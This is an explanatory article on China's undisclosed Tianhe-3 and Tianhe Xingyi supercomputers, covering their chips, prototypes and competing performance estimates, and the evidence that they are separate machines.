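# Tianhe-3 and Tianhe Xingyi: what is known about two undisclosed Chinese supercomputers

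## NUDT, the Tianhe series and the 2018 Tianhe-3 prototype

Tianhe-3 and Tianhe Xingyi are large Chinese supercomputers whose operators have published no official benchmark results. Tianhe-3 is in Tianjin, near Beijing, and Tianhe Xingyi is in Guangzhou, in southern China, where its operators unveiled it in December 2023. Outside observers widely believe that Tianhe-3 exceeds one exaflop, or 10^18 arithmetic operations per second, and many think the two names refer to the same machine.

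The secrecy is fairly new. The developers disclosed the processors, size and measured speed of the earlier flagships in the Tianhe series (the name means "Sky River", the Milky Way), and much of the same information about a small Tianhe-3 prototype finished in 2018. Those figures are too old to indicate China's current computing power, but they still show how the developers count speed and which chips they had to work with.

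### The university and the centres

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) designs the Tianhe machines. It is a military university, which Asia Times describes as affiliated with the People's Liberation Army. Yutong Lu, an NUDT computer scientist, told a conference audience that it had about 2,000 teachers and 15,000 students (Lu, in *Scalability-Centric System Design for Large Scale Computing*). Ruibo Wang, another NUDT computer scientist, said in a 2019 talk that the university was founded in Harbin in 1953, moved to Changsha in 1970 and took its present name in 1978 (Wang, in *Tianhe-3 and the exascale road in China*). In 1978 it also began work on Galaxy-I, China's first supercomputer, which appeared in 1983 with a peak of 100 million operations per second and was used for oil exploration and weather forecasting.

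NUDT develops the machines, and national supercomputing centres run them for outside users. The Ministry of Science and Technology approved the Tianjin centre in May 2009, according to China Daily's *Supercomputing efforts set to gain momentum in Tianjin* (2019). Five more centres followed in Shenzhen, Jinan, Changsha, Guangzhou and Wuxi. Tianjin received Tianhe-1A in 2010, and Guangzhou received Tianhe-2 in 2013.

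### How to read a supercomputer's speed

Supercomputer speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), where an operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. A teraflop is 10^12 FLOPS, a petaflop 10^15 and an exaflop 10^18. Most chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits. According to WikiChip, the Matrix-2000, a chip that NUDT designed for Tianhe-2A, peaks at 2.46 teraflops on 64-bit numbers and twice that on 32-bit numbers. Scientific machines are compared on 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), and *Post-exascale supercomputing* (Chen, Dongarra and Xu, 2018) defines exascale in FP64 terms.

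A supercomputer's peak performance is calculated from its hardware specifications. Each Matrix-2000 has 128 cores, and each core can finish 16 FP64 operations per clock cycle at 1.2 billion cycles a second, which gives the chip a peak of 2.4576 teraflops. Each node of Tianhe-2A, a computing unit with its own processors and memory, combines two of these chips with two Intel processors and peaks at 5.34 teraflops. With 17,792 nodes, the machine should reach about 95 petaflops, the figure the American computer scientist Jack Dongarra reported before its completion, according to HPCwire (2017). Its final entry on the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, lists the same number of cores but a peak of 100.7 petaflops, about 6% higher. A slightly faster clock in the finished machine would account for the difference.

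Operators measure sustained performance by running LINPACK, a benchmark that times the solution of one very large dense system of linear equations, and they submit the result if they want a place on the TOP500. Tianhe-2A sustained 61.4 petaflops out of a peak of 100.7, an efficiency of 61%. For the rest of the time, its arithmetic units were in effect idle, mostly waiting for data. Many scientific programs reach a far smaller share of the peak than LINPACK does.

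Energy-efficiency figures also depend on whether they use peak or LINPACK speed. Wang reports 5.4 gigaflops per watt for Tianhe-2A, which drew 18.5 megawatts, based on its peak speed. A June 2019 ranking shown at Russian Supercomputing Days (2019) lists 3.32 gigaflops per watt for the same machine, based on its LINPACK speed.

### From Tianhe-1A to Tianhe-2A

In November 2010, Tianhe-1A became the first Chinese machine to lead the TOP500, with a sustained performance of 2.57 petaflops and a peak of 4.70. Most of its computing power came from American chips (14,336 Intel processors and 7,168 Nvidia GPUs), though it also had 2,048 Chinese FT-1000 processors. The network connecting them was Chinese, and *China's Efforts on Supercomputing* (2019), a slide deck from the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, quotes Dongarra praising it.

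Tianhe-2 used the same design on a larger scale. Its 16,000 nodes paired Intel processors with Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators, chips that do bulk arithmetic under the direction of a general-purpose processor. It sustained 33.9 petaflops and ranked first on six consecutive lists, from June 2013 to November 2015. NUDT planned to double the machine's peak performance in 2015 by installing the next generation of Xeon Phi. But in February of that year the US government cut NUDT and its centres off from Intel's technology, which Wang's slides refer to only as "some reasons".

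NUDT replaced the Xeon Phi with the Matrix-2000. Dongarra judged the new chip roughly equal to the Intel model that NUDT could no longer buy, and was impressed that NUDT had developed it and its software in only about two years. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, was ready at the end of 2017 but could not regain first place, because another Chinese system, Sunway TaihuLight, had reached 93 petaflops in 2016 using only Chinese processors. NUDT entered the exascale contest with its own accelerator and network, but it still needed a replacement for the Intel general-purpose processors in Tianhe-2A.

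### Three prototypes

Under China's five-year plan for 2016–2020, the state would first pay several developers to build prototypes of exascale supercomputers, then choose among them for the full machines. The three teams were NUDT, the computer manufacturer Sugon, and the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology (NRCPC), which develops the Sunway series. Each built a 512-node system with a peak just above three petaflops, which made the prototypes easy to compare.

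NUDT began its project with the Tianjin centre in 2016. The centre first showed the hardware, three sets of equipment about two metres high, at a congress in Tianjin in May 2018, according to Xinhua's *China unveils sample machine for new-generation exascale supercomputer* (2018). The prototype passed the science ministry's acceptance tests on 22 July. Liu Guangming, the centre's director, then promised that the full Tianhe-3 would be in operation by 2020 and run 200 times faster than Tianhe-1, according to Xinhua's *China's prototype of exascale supercomputer passes tests* (2018). If Liu meant Tianhe-1A, 200 times its peak speed is 0.94 exaflops, close to one exaflop, but 200 times its sustained speed is only 0.51.

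That November, Depei Qian, the chief scientist of China's national supercomputing programme, compared the three prototypes at SC18, an American supercomputing conference. He gave a peak of 3.14 petaflops for the Tianhe system but said so little else about it that Feldman (2018), in *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes*, called it "still largely a mystery". 孙, 袁 and colleagues (2018) had published the measured speeds in China a month earlier in *2018 年中国高性能计算机性能 TOP100 排行榜*, a ranking of the country's hundred fastest computers by two Chinese professional bodies. Its column headings give the unit as gigaflops, but the entries for known machines make sense only as teraflops.

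| Prototype | Processors in use per node | Peak (petaflops) | Sustained (petaflops) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe (NUDT) | 3 Matrix-2000+ | 3.146 | 2.469 | 78.5% |
| Sunway (NRCPC) | 2 SW26010 | 3.130 | 2.556 | 81.7% |
| Sugon | 2 Hygon processors, 1 Hygon accelerator | 3.198 | 2.274 | 71.1% |

The manufacturers supplied these LINPACK results themselves, whereas the ranking marks the Tianhe-2A figure as tested or officially accepted. Nothing about the numbers looks odd, though. With 512 nodes, the Tianhe prototype came within 4% of the sustained speed of Tianhe-1A, which used 7,168 graphics chips. Its 78.5% efficiency is a poor guide to the full machine's, since efficiency tends to fall as a system grows. The programme's target for an exascale system was only 60%. All three prototypes are tiny by present standards. According to Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer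 tops global rankings with more than two quintillion calculations*, LineShine, the Shenzhen machine that took first place on the TOP500 in June 2026, exceeds two exaflops. That is about 800 times the speed of NUDT's prototype.

### The prototype's chips

NUDT's own account, *Brief Introduction of TianHe Exascale Prototype System* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2020), describes each node as having three Matrix-2000+ chips and calls them CPUs, the system's general-purpose processors. For some time, outsiders misidentified the prototype's processors. One early guess was an Arm processor, which uses the instruction set familiar from mobile phones. In 2019 The Next Platform, a trade publication, assumed that the nodes combined an unknown main processor with Matrix-2000+ accelerators.

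Three chips in each of 512 nodes, with 128 cores per chip, make 1,536 chips and 196,608 cores, which matches the core count in the Chinese ranking. Dividing the peak by the number of chips gives 2.05 teraflops per chip. At the chip's clock speed of 2 gigahertz, each core must then complete eight FP64 operations per cycle, half as many as a core of the older Matrix-2000. The Matrix-2000+ improved on its predecessor in power efficiency. Wang puts it at about 130 watts, compared with 240 for the Matrix-2000, so it delivered about 15 gigaflops per watt, up from ten.

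The installation in Tianjin also contained Arm processors, which explains some of the confusion. These were FT-2000+ chips from the Chinese designer Phytium, each with 64 cores and a peak of 614 gigaflops. *Deploying and scaling distributed parallel deep neural networks on the Tianhe-3 prototype* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists 128 nodes of this type with 32 cores each, equivalent to 64 chips. Together they would add about 39 teraflops, little more than 1% of the prototype's peak, and NUDT's total excludes them.

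Wei and colleagues also list 512 nodes of the Matrix-2000+ type, again with 32 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory each. That would make 16,384 cores, a twelfth of NUDT's figure, probably because the scheduling software offered users a quarter of a chip as one "node". NUDT's total of 98.3 terabytes of memory is consistent with this, as it equals 16 gigabytes for every 32 cores. The 512 in their table may have been carried over from the number of physical nodes, or it may count only the nodes open to them.

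### Deep-learning tests

The Tianjin centre opened the prototype to outside researchers, and more than 30 organisations tried it, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, according to CDRinfo's *China Tests New Tianhe-3 Exascale Supercomputer*. Two groups published results on neural networks, although the system had not been prepared for them.

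Wei and colleagues, at Xi'an Jiaotong University, found no deep-learning software on the machine and had to port PyTorch, a standard framework, themselves. Training AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on four Matrix-2000+ nodes took 142 minutes with MPI, the usual communication software on supercomputers, and 733 minutes with Gloo, an alternative.

They then trained LeNet, a very small network that recognises handwritten digits, on single nodes. Both chips were fastest with two parallel processes, taking 4.0 minutes on the FT-2000+ and 4.6 on the Matrix-2000+. Training slowed with more processes. With 32, the FT-2000+ took 52 minutes, and the Matrix-2000+ ran out of memory beyond 20. Wei and colleagues attribute this to competition for shared memory and communication overhead. Their set-up made both problems worse because they kept the batch at 128 images regardless of the number of processes,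 so 32 processes had four images each. Training times for the larger networks AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18 fell as the group added nodes, up to 32 for the FT-2000+ and 128 for the Matrix-2000+.

The other group timed the two operations that dominate such networks, matrix multiplication and convolution. The Next Platform reported that both chips performed weakly on one input at a time and much better on batches. On batches the FT-2000+ came close to its peak, while slow memory held the Matrix-2000+ back, probably because it has less memory bandwidth relative to its peak speed. By a rough calculation, the FT-2000+ can fetch 204.8 gigabytes a second, about a third of a byte for every operation at peak speed. If the Matrix-2000+ kept the eight memory channels of its predecessor at the same speed, it had about 154 gigabytes a second for more than three times as many operations, or less than a tenth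 of a byte each. LINPACK reuses its data so heavily that this shortage has little effect on the 78.5% efficiency measured with it.

### The plan for the full machine

The prototype's chips used too much power to scale up to an exascale system. At 130 watts for two teraflops, the processors alone would have drawn about 65 megawatts, while the programme's target of 30 gigaflops per watt allowed 33 megawatts for the whole machine. Wang's 2019 design therefore relied on two new chips: a 64-core CPU of at least 2 teraflops, and the Matrix-3000 (MT-3000), an accelerator of at least 10 teraflops. Each blade would hold eight chips, each frame 32 blades, each cabinet four frames, and the machine 100 cabinets, for a total of 12,800 blades.

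The machine's peak speed depends on what each blade contains. The Next Platform assumed that every blade held eight CPUs and eight accelerators, for 96 teraflops per blade. It calculated a peak of 1.29 exaflops, although its numbers multiply to 1.23. Wang's slides instead point to "two kinds of compute blade", one with eight CPUs (16 teraflops) and the other with eight accelerators (80 teraflops). The peak would be 1.02 exaflops with accelerator blades only and 0.61 with equal numbers of each kind. At these minimum chip speeds, about 97% of the blades would need to hold accelerators for the machine to reach one exaflop.

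The completion date was as uncertain as the speed. Before the prototype passed its tests, Qian had already conceded that Tianhe-3 might miss its end-of-2020 target by six months to a year (quoted in Feldman, *A Tightening Exascale Race Reveals Underlying Forces Shaping Supercomputing*, 2018). In July 2019 the Tianjin centre moved the expected completion to around 2021.

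## The full Tianhe-3: its processor, size and speed

NUDT built Tianhe-3 around the MT-3000, a single chip that combines general-purpose and accelerator cores, instead of the separate CPU and accelerator planned in 2019. Each node has one MT-3000. NUDT's engineers have described the chip in detail, along with a 1,024-node prototype, but there are no official figures for the full machine. Four unofficial accounts put its peak between 1.3 and 2.05 exaflops. The chip's specifications can help check these estimates.

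### The MT-3000

The chip has two zones, according to *Programming Bare-Metal Accelerators with Heterogeneous Threading Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The general-purpose zone has 16 CPU cores running at 2.0 gigahertz. The acceleration zone runs at 1.2 gigahertz and has four clusters. Each cluster has 24 arrays, each with one control core and 16 accelerator cores, so the chip has 96 control cores and 1,536 accelerator cores.

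A calculation starts on the CPU cores, which run Linux. They load the compiled program into a cluster's memory, give it the location of its data and start the control cores. Each control core then sends a single stream of instructions to its 16 accelerator cores, which all carry out the same instruction at once on different numbers. When they finish, the control cores send the CPU cores an interrupt signal.

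Each accelerator core has three arithmetic units, and each unit can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle. At 1.2 gigahertz, 1,536 cores doing six operations per cycle reach 11.06 teraflops in FP64. NUDT's figure for the chip is slightly higher, 11.6 teraflops, perhaps because it includes the CPU and control cores. NUDT also reports 45.4 gigaflops per watt, which implies that the chip draws about 256 watts. This is about three times the efficiency of the Matrix-2000+ in the 2018 prototype.

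The accelerator cores have no operating system, so programmers or their software libraries must decide where to keep data among five kinds of memory.

| Memory | Capacity | Cores it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar memory | 64 kilobytes | One control core |
| Array memory | 768 kilobytes | The 16 accelerator cores of one array |
| Global shared memory | 6 megabytes | One cluster |
| High-bandwidth shared memory | 48 megabytes | One cluster |
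| DDR4 main memory | 32 gigabytes | One cluster |

Accelerator cores can reach only the memory of their own cluster, so programming the chip is much like programming four small computers. The CPU cores have to manage any transfer between clusters because they can reach the shared and main memory of all four.

The main memory is also slow. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (Lu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts its actual bandwidth at about 120 gigabytes a second for the whole chip. The MT-3000 can do almost 100 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so to run at its peak it must use each 64-bit number it fetches nearly 800 times. The Next Platform gives a much higher figure, 204 gigabytes a second for each cluster. That is the combined speed of eight fast DDR4 channels, so it is probably the theoretical bandwidth of the whole chip.

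The array memories are far faster. Each can deliver 512 bytes per cycle, and together all 96 can deliver about 59 terabytes a second. Efficient programs therefore copy a block of data into array memory and reuse it as much as possible before fetching the next. When Fang and colleagues wrote a matrix multiplication this way, it ran 392 times faster than a plain parallel version. Small tasks still run inefficiently because, even with NUDT's improved software, starting work on a cluster's 24 control cores takes about 400 microseconds, enough time for the cluster to do more than a billion operations.

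The chip's manufacturer is not publicly known. The Next Platform guesses that it is SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, using a 14-, 10- or 7-nanometre process. It doubts that SMIC could fit so many transistors on a single piece of silicon at 14 nanometres, yet the published layout appears to show a single piece. This suggests a process finer than 14 nanometres, but the evidence is weak.

### Running language models

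Lu and colleagues at Beihang University in Beijing tested how well the MT-3000 runs large language models. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and must read their parameters from memory for each token, which is hard for a chip with so little bandwidth. The group used Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They processed requests in batches, so that each reading of the parameters served several requests, and merged successive steps of the calculation to keep intermediate results on the chip. These and other changes raised the output of the 7-billion-parameter model on three chips from about 1 token a second to 321.

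The group then compared the MT-3000 with Nvidia chips. With prompts of 512 tokens, eight MT-3000s produced 781 tokens a second on the smallest model, against 481 for two V100S cards. Ten MT-3000s produced 975, against 584 for one A800. The 13-billion-parameter model ran slower on the MT-3000s than on the Nvidia cards with these prompts, but faster with prompts twice as long. Only the MT-3000s could run the 70-billion-parameter model, at 64 tokens a second. At 16 bits per parameter, that model takes up about 140 gigabytes, more than the Nvidia cards could hold.

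Lu and colleagues chose the numbers of MT-3000s and Nvidia A800s so that the two groups would have about the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. However, their formula counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation, whereas Nvidia's specifications count them as two. By Nvidia's method, each MT-3000 peaks at 64.8 teraflops, not 32.4, so the MT-3000s together had about twice the peak speed of the A800s. On the smallest model, each A800 was six times as fast as each MT-3000. At that rate, 110,000 MT-3000s, roughly the number reported for the full Tianhe-3, would do the work of about 18,000 A800s.

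### The 1,024-node prototype

NUDT also built a prototype supercomputer with 1,024 MT-3000s. The Next Platform, citing NUDT's description, gives it a peak of 11.88 petaflops and a LINPACK efficiency of 82.1%. Its sustained speed was therefore about 9.75 petaflops, four times that of the 2018 prototype. A single chip reached 90.1% efficiency, and NUDT projected about 75% for a machine of 100 cabinets.

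The prototype had 1,024 chips, the same number as one cabinet of the machine planned in 2019, so it may have been a single such cabinet. A hundred of these cabinets would hold 102,400 chips, with a peak of 1.19 exaflops and a sustained speed of 0.89 exaflops at 75% efficiency. The Next Platform reports 256 chips per cabinet and eight cabinets in the prototype, but that would make 2,048 chips, twice the actual number.

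The prototype also helps to settle a disagreement about the chip's peak. The Next Platform argues that 11.6 teraflops is the chip's speed on LINPACK, and that at 90.1% efficiency its peak must be 12.87. But 1,024 chips at 11.6 teraflops make the 11.88 petaflops reported for the prototype, which NUDT calls its peak. At 12.87 teraflops each, they would make 13.18 petaflops. The accelerator cores cannot supply the extra speed, because they reach only 11.06 teraflops at 1.2 gigahertz. A paper on simulating neutrons in nuclear reactors, *An efficient heterogeneous parallel algorithm of the 3D MOC*, which has co-authors at NUDT, also gives 11.6 teraflops as the chip's peak.

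### Four accounts of the full machine

The earliest figures came in October 2021 from an anonymous source in the United States, who said Tianhe-3 had run LINPACK that March. The source put the peak speed at 1.3 exaflops and said the sustained speed was high enough to count as exascale, but gave no exact figure for it. The same year, David Kahaner, an American specialist in Asian computing, put the peak at 1.7 exaflops and the sustained speed at 1.3.

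In early 2024 The Next Platform repeated a rumour of a machine with a peak speed of 2.05 exaflops and a sustained speed of 1.57. It placed the machine in Guangzhou and took it to be Tianhe-3. The most recent account is by Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who have used the machine. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* reports more than 110,000 nodes and a peak of 1.6 exaflops in FP64.

| Account | Type of evidence | Peak (exaflops) | Sustained (exaflops) | Chips needed at 11.6 teraflops |
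|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous source, 2021 | Second-hand report of a LINPACK run | 1.3 | "Exascale" | 112,000 |
| Kahaner, 2021 | Expert's report, no published data | 1.7 | 1.3 | 147,000 |
| The Next Platform, 2024 | Rumour | 2.05 | 1.57 | 177,000 |
| Han and colleagues, 2026 | Description by users | 1.6 | Not given | 138,000 |

The two reports from 2021 linked the machine to the chips of the 2018 prototype. That was almost certainly a mistake, because those chips would have drawn about 82 megawatts at 1.3 exaflops, whereas 110,000 MT-3000s at 256 watts each draw 28 megawatts.

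The speeds in those reports could still be right. The anonymous source's peak of 1.3 exaflops requires 112,000 MT-3000s, which fits well with the "more than 110,000" nodes that Han and colleagues reported more than four years later. To sustain one exaflop, such a machine would need 77% efficiency, slightly above NUDT's projection for 100 cabinets. But the source also spoke of a Chinese programme to build a 20-exaflop machine by 2025, and none is publicly known.

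The rumoured 2.05 exaflops is harder to defend. The Next Platform calculated that 160,000 chips would produce it, but worked backwards from the rumour to get that number, so the calculation isn't independent evidence. It also used the peak of 12.87 teraflops per chip. At 11.6 teraflops per chip, 160,000 chips would peak at 1.86 exaflops. To sustain 1.57 exaflops, they would need an efficiency of 85%, which is higher than the prototype achieved with only 1,024 nodes.

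Han and colleagues' figures are inconsistent. They give each node a speed of up to 11.5 teraflops, so 110,000 nodes would peak at 1.27 exaflops. A peak of 1.6 exaflops would require about 139,000 nodes, and "more than 110,000" probably does not mean that many.

A faster clock could explain the difference. If 110,000 chips peak at 1.6 exaflops, each must reach 14.5 teraflops, which its accelerator cores would do at about 1.58 gigahertz. Lu and colleagues' measurements suggest that the MT-3000 can run faster than its published 1.2 gigahertz. At 1.2 gigahertz, one cluster could complete at most 5.53 trillion 16-bit multiply-and-add steps a second, but they measured 5.69 trillion. They give the theoretical maximum as 8.1 trillion, which corresponds to a clock of 1.76 gigahertz. At that clock speed, 110,000 chips would peak at 1.78 exaflops in FP64, which is also enough for Kahaner's figure but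 not for 2.05 exaflops.

It is unclear whether all of Tianhe-3 runs at such a speed, because a faster clock uses more power and Lu and colleagues published results for at most 18 chips. The best-supported peak is therefore about 1.3 exaflops, with 1.6 possible if the chips run well above 1.2 gigahertz. Both peaks exceed one exaflop, but the sustained speed may not. At 75% efficiency, it would be about 0.95 exaflops for 110,000 chips at the published clock speed, or 1.2 exaflops if the peak is 1.6.

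### Published runs and rankings

Han and colleagues used between 256 and 8,192 nodes of Tianhe-3 to simulate how radiation damages the steel of nuclear reactor vessels. With 32 times as many nodes, the program ran 29.4 times faster, an efficiency of 92%. This was a favourable case because the program divides the steel into separate blocks of 844 billion atoms that exchange no data during the simulation. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the network would handle a program whose parts need to communicate.

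The largest run used about 7% of the reported 110,000 nodes, and the nodes it used have a combined peak of 95 petaflops. The run confirms that a large MT-3000 machine is in use, but the total node count still depends on the group's description.

A procurement notice that The Next Platform quoted in December 2023 is evidence that the machine is in Tianjin. The buyer wanted 360,000 node hours on MT-3000 processors to calculate wind fields, and justified its choice of supplier by saying that only the Tianjin centre could provide them. The order is equivalent to only about 41 nodes running for a year, which is too small to help establish the machine's size.

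Tianhe machines from Tianjin also appear on the Graph500, which ranks computers by how quickly they search very large networks of linked data. A "Tianhe Exascale Prototype Upgrade System" with 2,048 nodes is fifth on its list for finding shortest paths. These nodes use the 64-core FT-2000V processor, not the MT-3000. The "Exa-node Prototype" entries from Tianjin on Graph500's other main list, for breadth-first search, are single nodes that also use the FT-2000V.

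Announcements about these rankings can mislead, because a top entry may be a single node rather than a full supercomputer. In November 2024, NUDT's *Tianhe supercomputer tops GreenGraph 500 Big Data and Small Data ranking* (2024) reported that Tianhe supercomputers in Tianjin and Changsha had topped the two energy-efficiency lists. A year later, Tianhe entries from the two cities still led those lists, and Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) shows that each was a single 64-core node. The Changsha entry used Intel processors.

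The TOP500 still has no result for Tianhe-3. China had reported no big new system except LineShine by the November 2026 list, according to TOP500 (2026).

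## Tianhe Xingyi, and whether it is the same machine

Tianhe Xingyi, which entered service in Guangzhou in 2024, is almost certainly separate from Tianhe-3 and much smaller. In June 2024 a branch of the Guangzhou centre gave Xingyi's peak as 30 petaflops, about a fortieth of the best-supported figure for Tianhe-3. Some Western observers concluded that the two were the same machine because a 2.05-exaflop supercomputer was rumoured to be in Guangzhou.

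### Launch, service and upgrade

The National Supercomputer Center in Guangzhou unveiled Xingyi on 6 December 2023, at a conference on supercomputing applications. The centre's director was Yutong Lu, the NUDT computer scientist who was later chief designer of LineShine, according to 广东省高性能计算学会's *重磅登顶全球 TOP500* (2026). She said Xingyi used a Chinese architecture, high-performance multi-core processors, a fast network and large-scale storage (马, *国家超算广州中心发布新一代国产超算系统*, 2023). The centre claimed that Xingyi had a multiple of Tianhe-2's capacity in several areas, including general-purpose CPU computing, networking and storage, but gave no figures.

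Chen Zhiguang, the deputy director, put Xingyi's general computing power at about five times that of Tianhe-2A, according to Asia Times (2023), but gave no details of its processors, network or memory.

Xingyi had been nearing completion that April, according to *「天河二號」應用介紹及案例分享會* (2023), an event notice from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). Regular service began in 2024. That June, the centre's branch in Nansha, a district of Guangzhou, helped introduce the machine at two Hong Kong universities. Everyone who attended the training session announced in HKUST's *新壹代國產超算系統「天河星逸」宣講及培訓會* (2024) could get 100,000 free core hours, enough to run a 64-core node for 65 days.

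The Chinese University of Hong Kong's notice for the other session, *新一代國產超算系統「天河星逸」宣講及座談會* (2024), gives specifications for the machine's first phase, of the kind that Chen had withheld in December. *A Benchmark Test of Boson Sampling on Tianhe-2 Supercomputer* (2016), a physics paper, gives comparable figures for Tianhe-2 as first built.

| | Tianhe-2 | Xingyi, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in FP64 | 54.9 petaflops | 30 petaflops |
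| CPU cores per node | 24, plus accelerators | 64 |
| Memory per node | 88 gigabytes | 512 gigabytes |
| Storage | 12.4 petabytes | 50 petabytes |

Xingyi's initial peak was therefore lower than that of the ten-year-old machine it was meant to improve on, and less than a third of Tianhe-2A's. The notice also lists 300 quadrillion operations a second for AI work, but doesn't state the precision. It lists the network's bandwidth between two points as 400 gigabits a second, counting both directions.

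The centre finished a second phase in 2025, citing growing demand for AI in science. Participants in an introductory session that October could take their 10,000 free hours as CPU or GPU time, according to HKUST's *新一代國產超算系統「天河星逸」二期升級宣講會* (2025). One of the speakers, a physicist at the university, had used Xingyi's GPUs to train a neural network that calculates how the free energy of a physical system changes with temperature. The centre has not said who made the GPUs or how many it has.

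### What "five times" refers to

Chen's comparison could refer to either version of Tianhe-2, because Chinese officials often use that name for the upgraded machine too. It is also unclear whether "general computing power" includes the accelerators.

Each node has two Intel processors, and *Cyber-physical oil spill monitoring and detection for offshore petroleum risk management service* gives them 12 cores each at 2.2 gigahertz. At eight FP64 operations per core per cycle, the pair peaks at 422 gigaflops. The Intel processors therefore contribute 7.5 petaflops to the peak of Tianhe-2A, which has 17,792 nodes, and 6.8 petaflops to the peak of the original machine, which has 16,000. Nearly all the rest comes from the accelerators.

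| Possible baseline | Peak (petaflops) | Five times that peak | Xingyi's 30 petaflops as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tianhe-2A | 100.7 | 504 | 0.3 |
| All of the original Tianhe-2 | 54.9 | 275 | 0.5 |
| Intel processors of Tianhe-2A | 7.5 | 38 | 4.0 |
| Intel processors of the original Tianhe-2 | 6.8 | 34 | 4.4 |

None of these readings makes Xingyi an exascale machine, and only the two that leave out the accelerators come close to the published peak. Chen may have rounded up or compared the speed of real programs instead of peak speeds. Storage also grew about fourfold, which fits the centre's claim that it grew several times over.

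Leaving out the accelerators makes sense for a centre with many kinds of users, because programs written for ordinary processors gain nothing from them. The oil-spill group, for example, ran all 20 of its simulations on ten nodes without accelerators because the simulations depended so heavily on CPUs. Xingyi was a large improvement for this kind of work, but programs that made good use of accelerators could still run faster on Tianhe-2A.

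However, the 30 petaflops may not come entirely from CPUs. The figure for AI work is ten times the FP64 peak, whereas a processor that splits its 64-bit units to handle 8-bit numbers gains a factor of eight. The first phase may therefore have included some specialised AI hardware. If that hardware also contributes to the FP64 peak, the CPUs' share is below 30 petaflops and their advantage over Tianhe-2A is less than fourfold.

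### The builder and the processors

The centre did not name Xingyi's builder at the launch. NUDT is the obvious candidate, though the evidence is circumstantial. It designed the earlier Tianhe machines, and Liao Xiangke, who led the design of Tianhe-2, spoke at the launch. Xingyi's network is also a Chinese design, as NUDT's networks are.

Tianhe Xingyi's processors are equally uncertain. On the day of the launch, The Next Platform suggested the MT-3000, but called this "our own extrapolation" and said it was waiting for confirmation. The published node figures alone do not rule the chip out. They differ from those of a Tianhe-3 node, which has one MT-3000 with 16 general-purpose cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, according to Han and colleagues. But they match four MT-3000s, which would have 64 general-purpose cores and 512 gigabytes.

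The centre's claim to offer a multiple of Tianhe-2's general-purpose CPU capacity is much harder to reconcile with a machine built from about 2,600 MT-3000s. Those chips would provide 30 petaflops, but almost all of it would come from their accelerator cores. The Next Platform estimates that the 16 general-purpose cores on each chip reach only about 140 gigaflops, so 2,600 chips would total 0.36 petaflops of CPU computing, a twentieth of what Tianhe-2A's Intel processors can do.

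A 64-core CPU is more likely. NUDT's 2019 plan for Tianhe-3 included one with a peak of at least 2 teraflops, and 15,000 of them would provide 30 petaflops. Phytium's older FT-2000+ also has 64 cores, but Xingyi would need about 49,000 of those. Both matches are guesses, because the centre has not published the number of nodes.

### How observers came to treat them as one machine

Part of the confusion began with the translation of *beizeng* (倍增), a word in the Chinese reports of the launch that can mean either "double" or "multiply". The Next Platform wrote that Xingyi doubled the performance of Tianhe-2. Moss's *China unveils Tianhe Xingyi supercomputer* said the same and gave Tianhe-2's peak as 100 petaflops. The official English report, Xinhua's *China rolls out new-generation supercomputer* (2023), said only that Xingyi had "outperformed" Tianhe-2.

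The English reports also left out that the doubling applied only to general-purpose CPU computing, and this omission mattered more. Doubling the speed of the whole Tianhe-2A gives about 200 petaflops, while doubling the speed of its CPUs gives 15. When The Next Platform returned to the subject in early 2024, it rejected the 200-petaflop figure because a machine of that size "would not break any records". It concluded that there had been a translation error and preferred the rumoured 2.05 exaflops. It was right about the translation, but the full Chinese statement suggests a machine well below 200 petaflops.

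The names added to the confusion. Xingyi has the family name of the Tianhe series but no number, so it could be mistaken for a nickname for the missing Tianhe-3. One Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times asked why it was not called Tianhe-4, and suggested that the centre wanted to avoid alarming the United States with a name that implied exascale speed. A simpler explanation is that the machine was nowhere near exascale. The two centres also describe their machines in similar terms. Guangzhou calls Xingyi a "new-generation" Chinese supercomputer, while Lu and colleagues call the MT-3000 machine the "Tianhe new-generation supercomputer".

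The Next Platform first placed Tianhe-3 in Tianjin. In early 2024 it said it had made this mistake because Tianhe-1 had been there, and that Tianhe-3 was in Guangzhou, the home of Tianhe-2 and Tianhe-2A. But the Tianjin centre had been announcing Tianhe-3 as its own since 2018. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood also lists Tianhe-3 and Xingyi as one exascale-class machine in Guangzhou with MT-3000 processors. His source for the processors is The Next Platform's article, so his entry adds little independent support.

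### The evidence for two machines

The dates are hard to reconcile with a single machine. The anonymous American source said Tianhe-3 was running LINPACK in March 2021, two years before Guangzhou's new system was complete. That report is second-hand, but there is better evidence that an MT-3000 machine was operating in Tianjin before Xingyi entered regular service.

It comes from the procurement notice for wind-field calculations. The Next Platform quoted the notice on 6 December 2023, the day Xingyi launched, and dated it to "this year". The notice lists two main systems at the Tianjin centre, Tianhe-1A and a "Tianhe new generation system" whose nodes use the MT-3000.

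The buyer's statement that only Tianjin could offer the chip does not prove that Xingyi lacks it, since Xingyi was not yet in regular service. The buyer also had a reason to overstate this, because it wanted to buy from Tianjin without inviting other bids. But the notice shows that the Tianjin centre already had the chip in a working system. Xingyi could be the real Tianhe-3 only if Guangzhou had a second, larger MT-3000 machine, and the 30-petaflop peak rules that out for the first phase. Even if every chip in that phase were an MT-3000, it would have about 2% as many as the 110,000 that Han and colleagues report for Tianhe-3.

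The GPU service is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. A machine built from MT-3000s already has accelerators and doesn't need GPUs, but an operator could still add some for customers whose AI software requires them.

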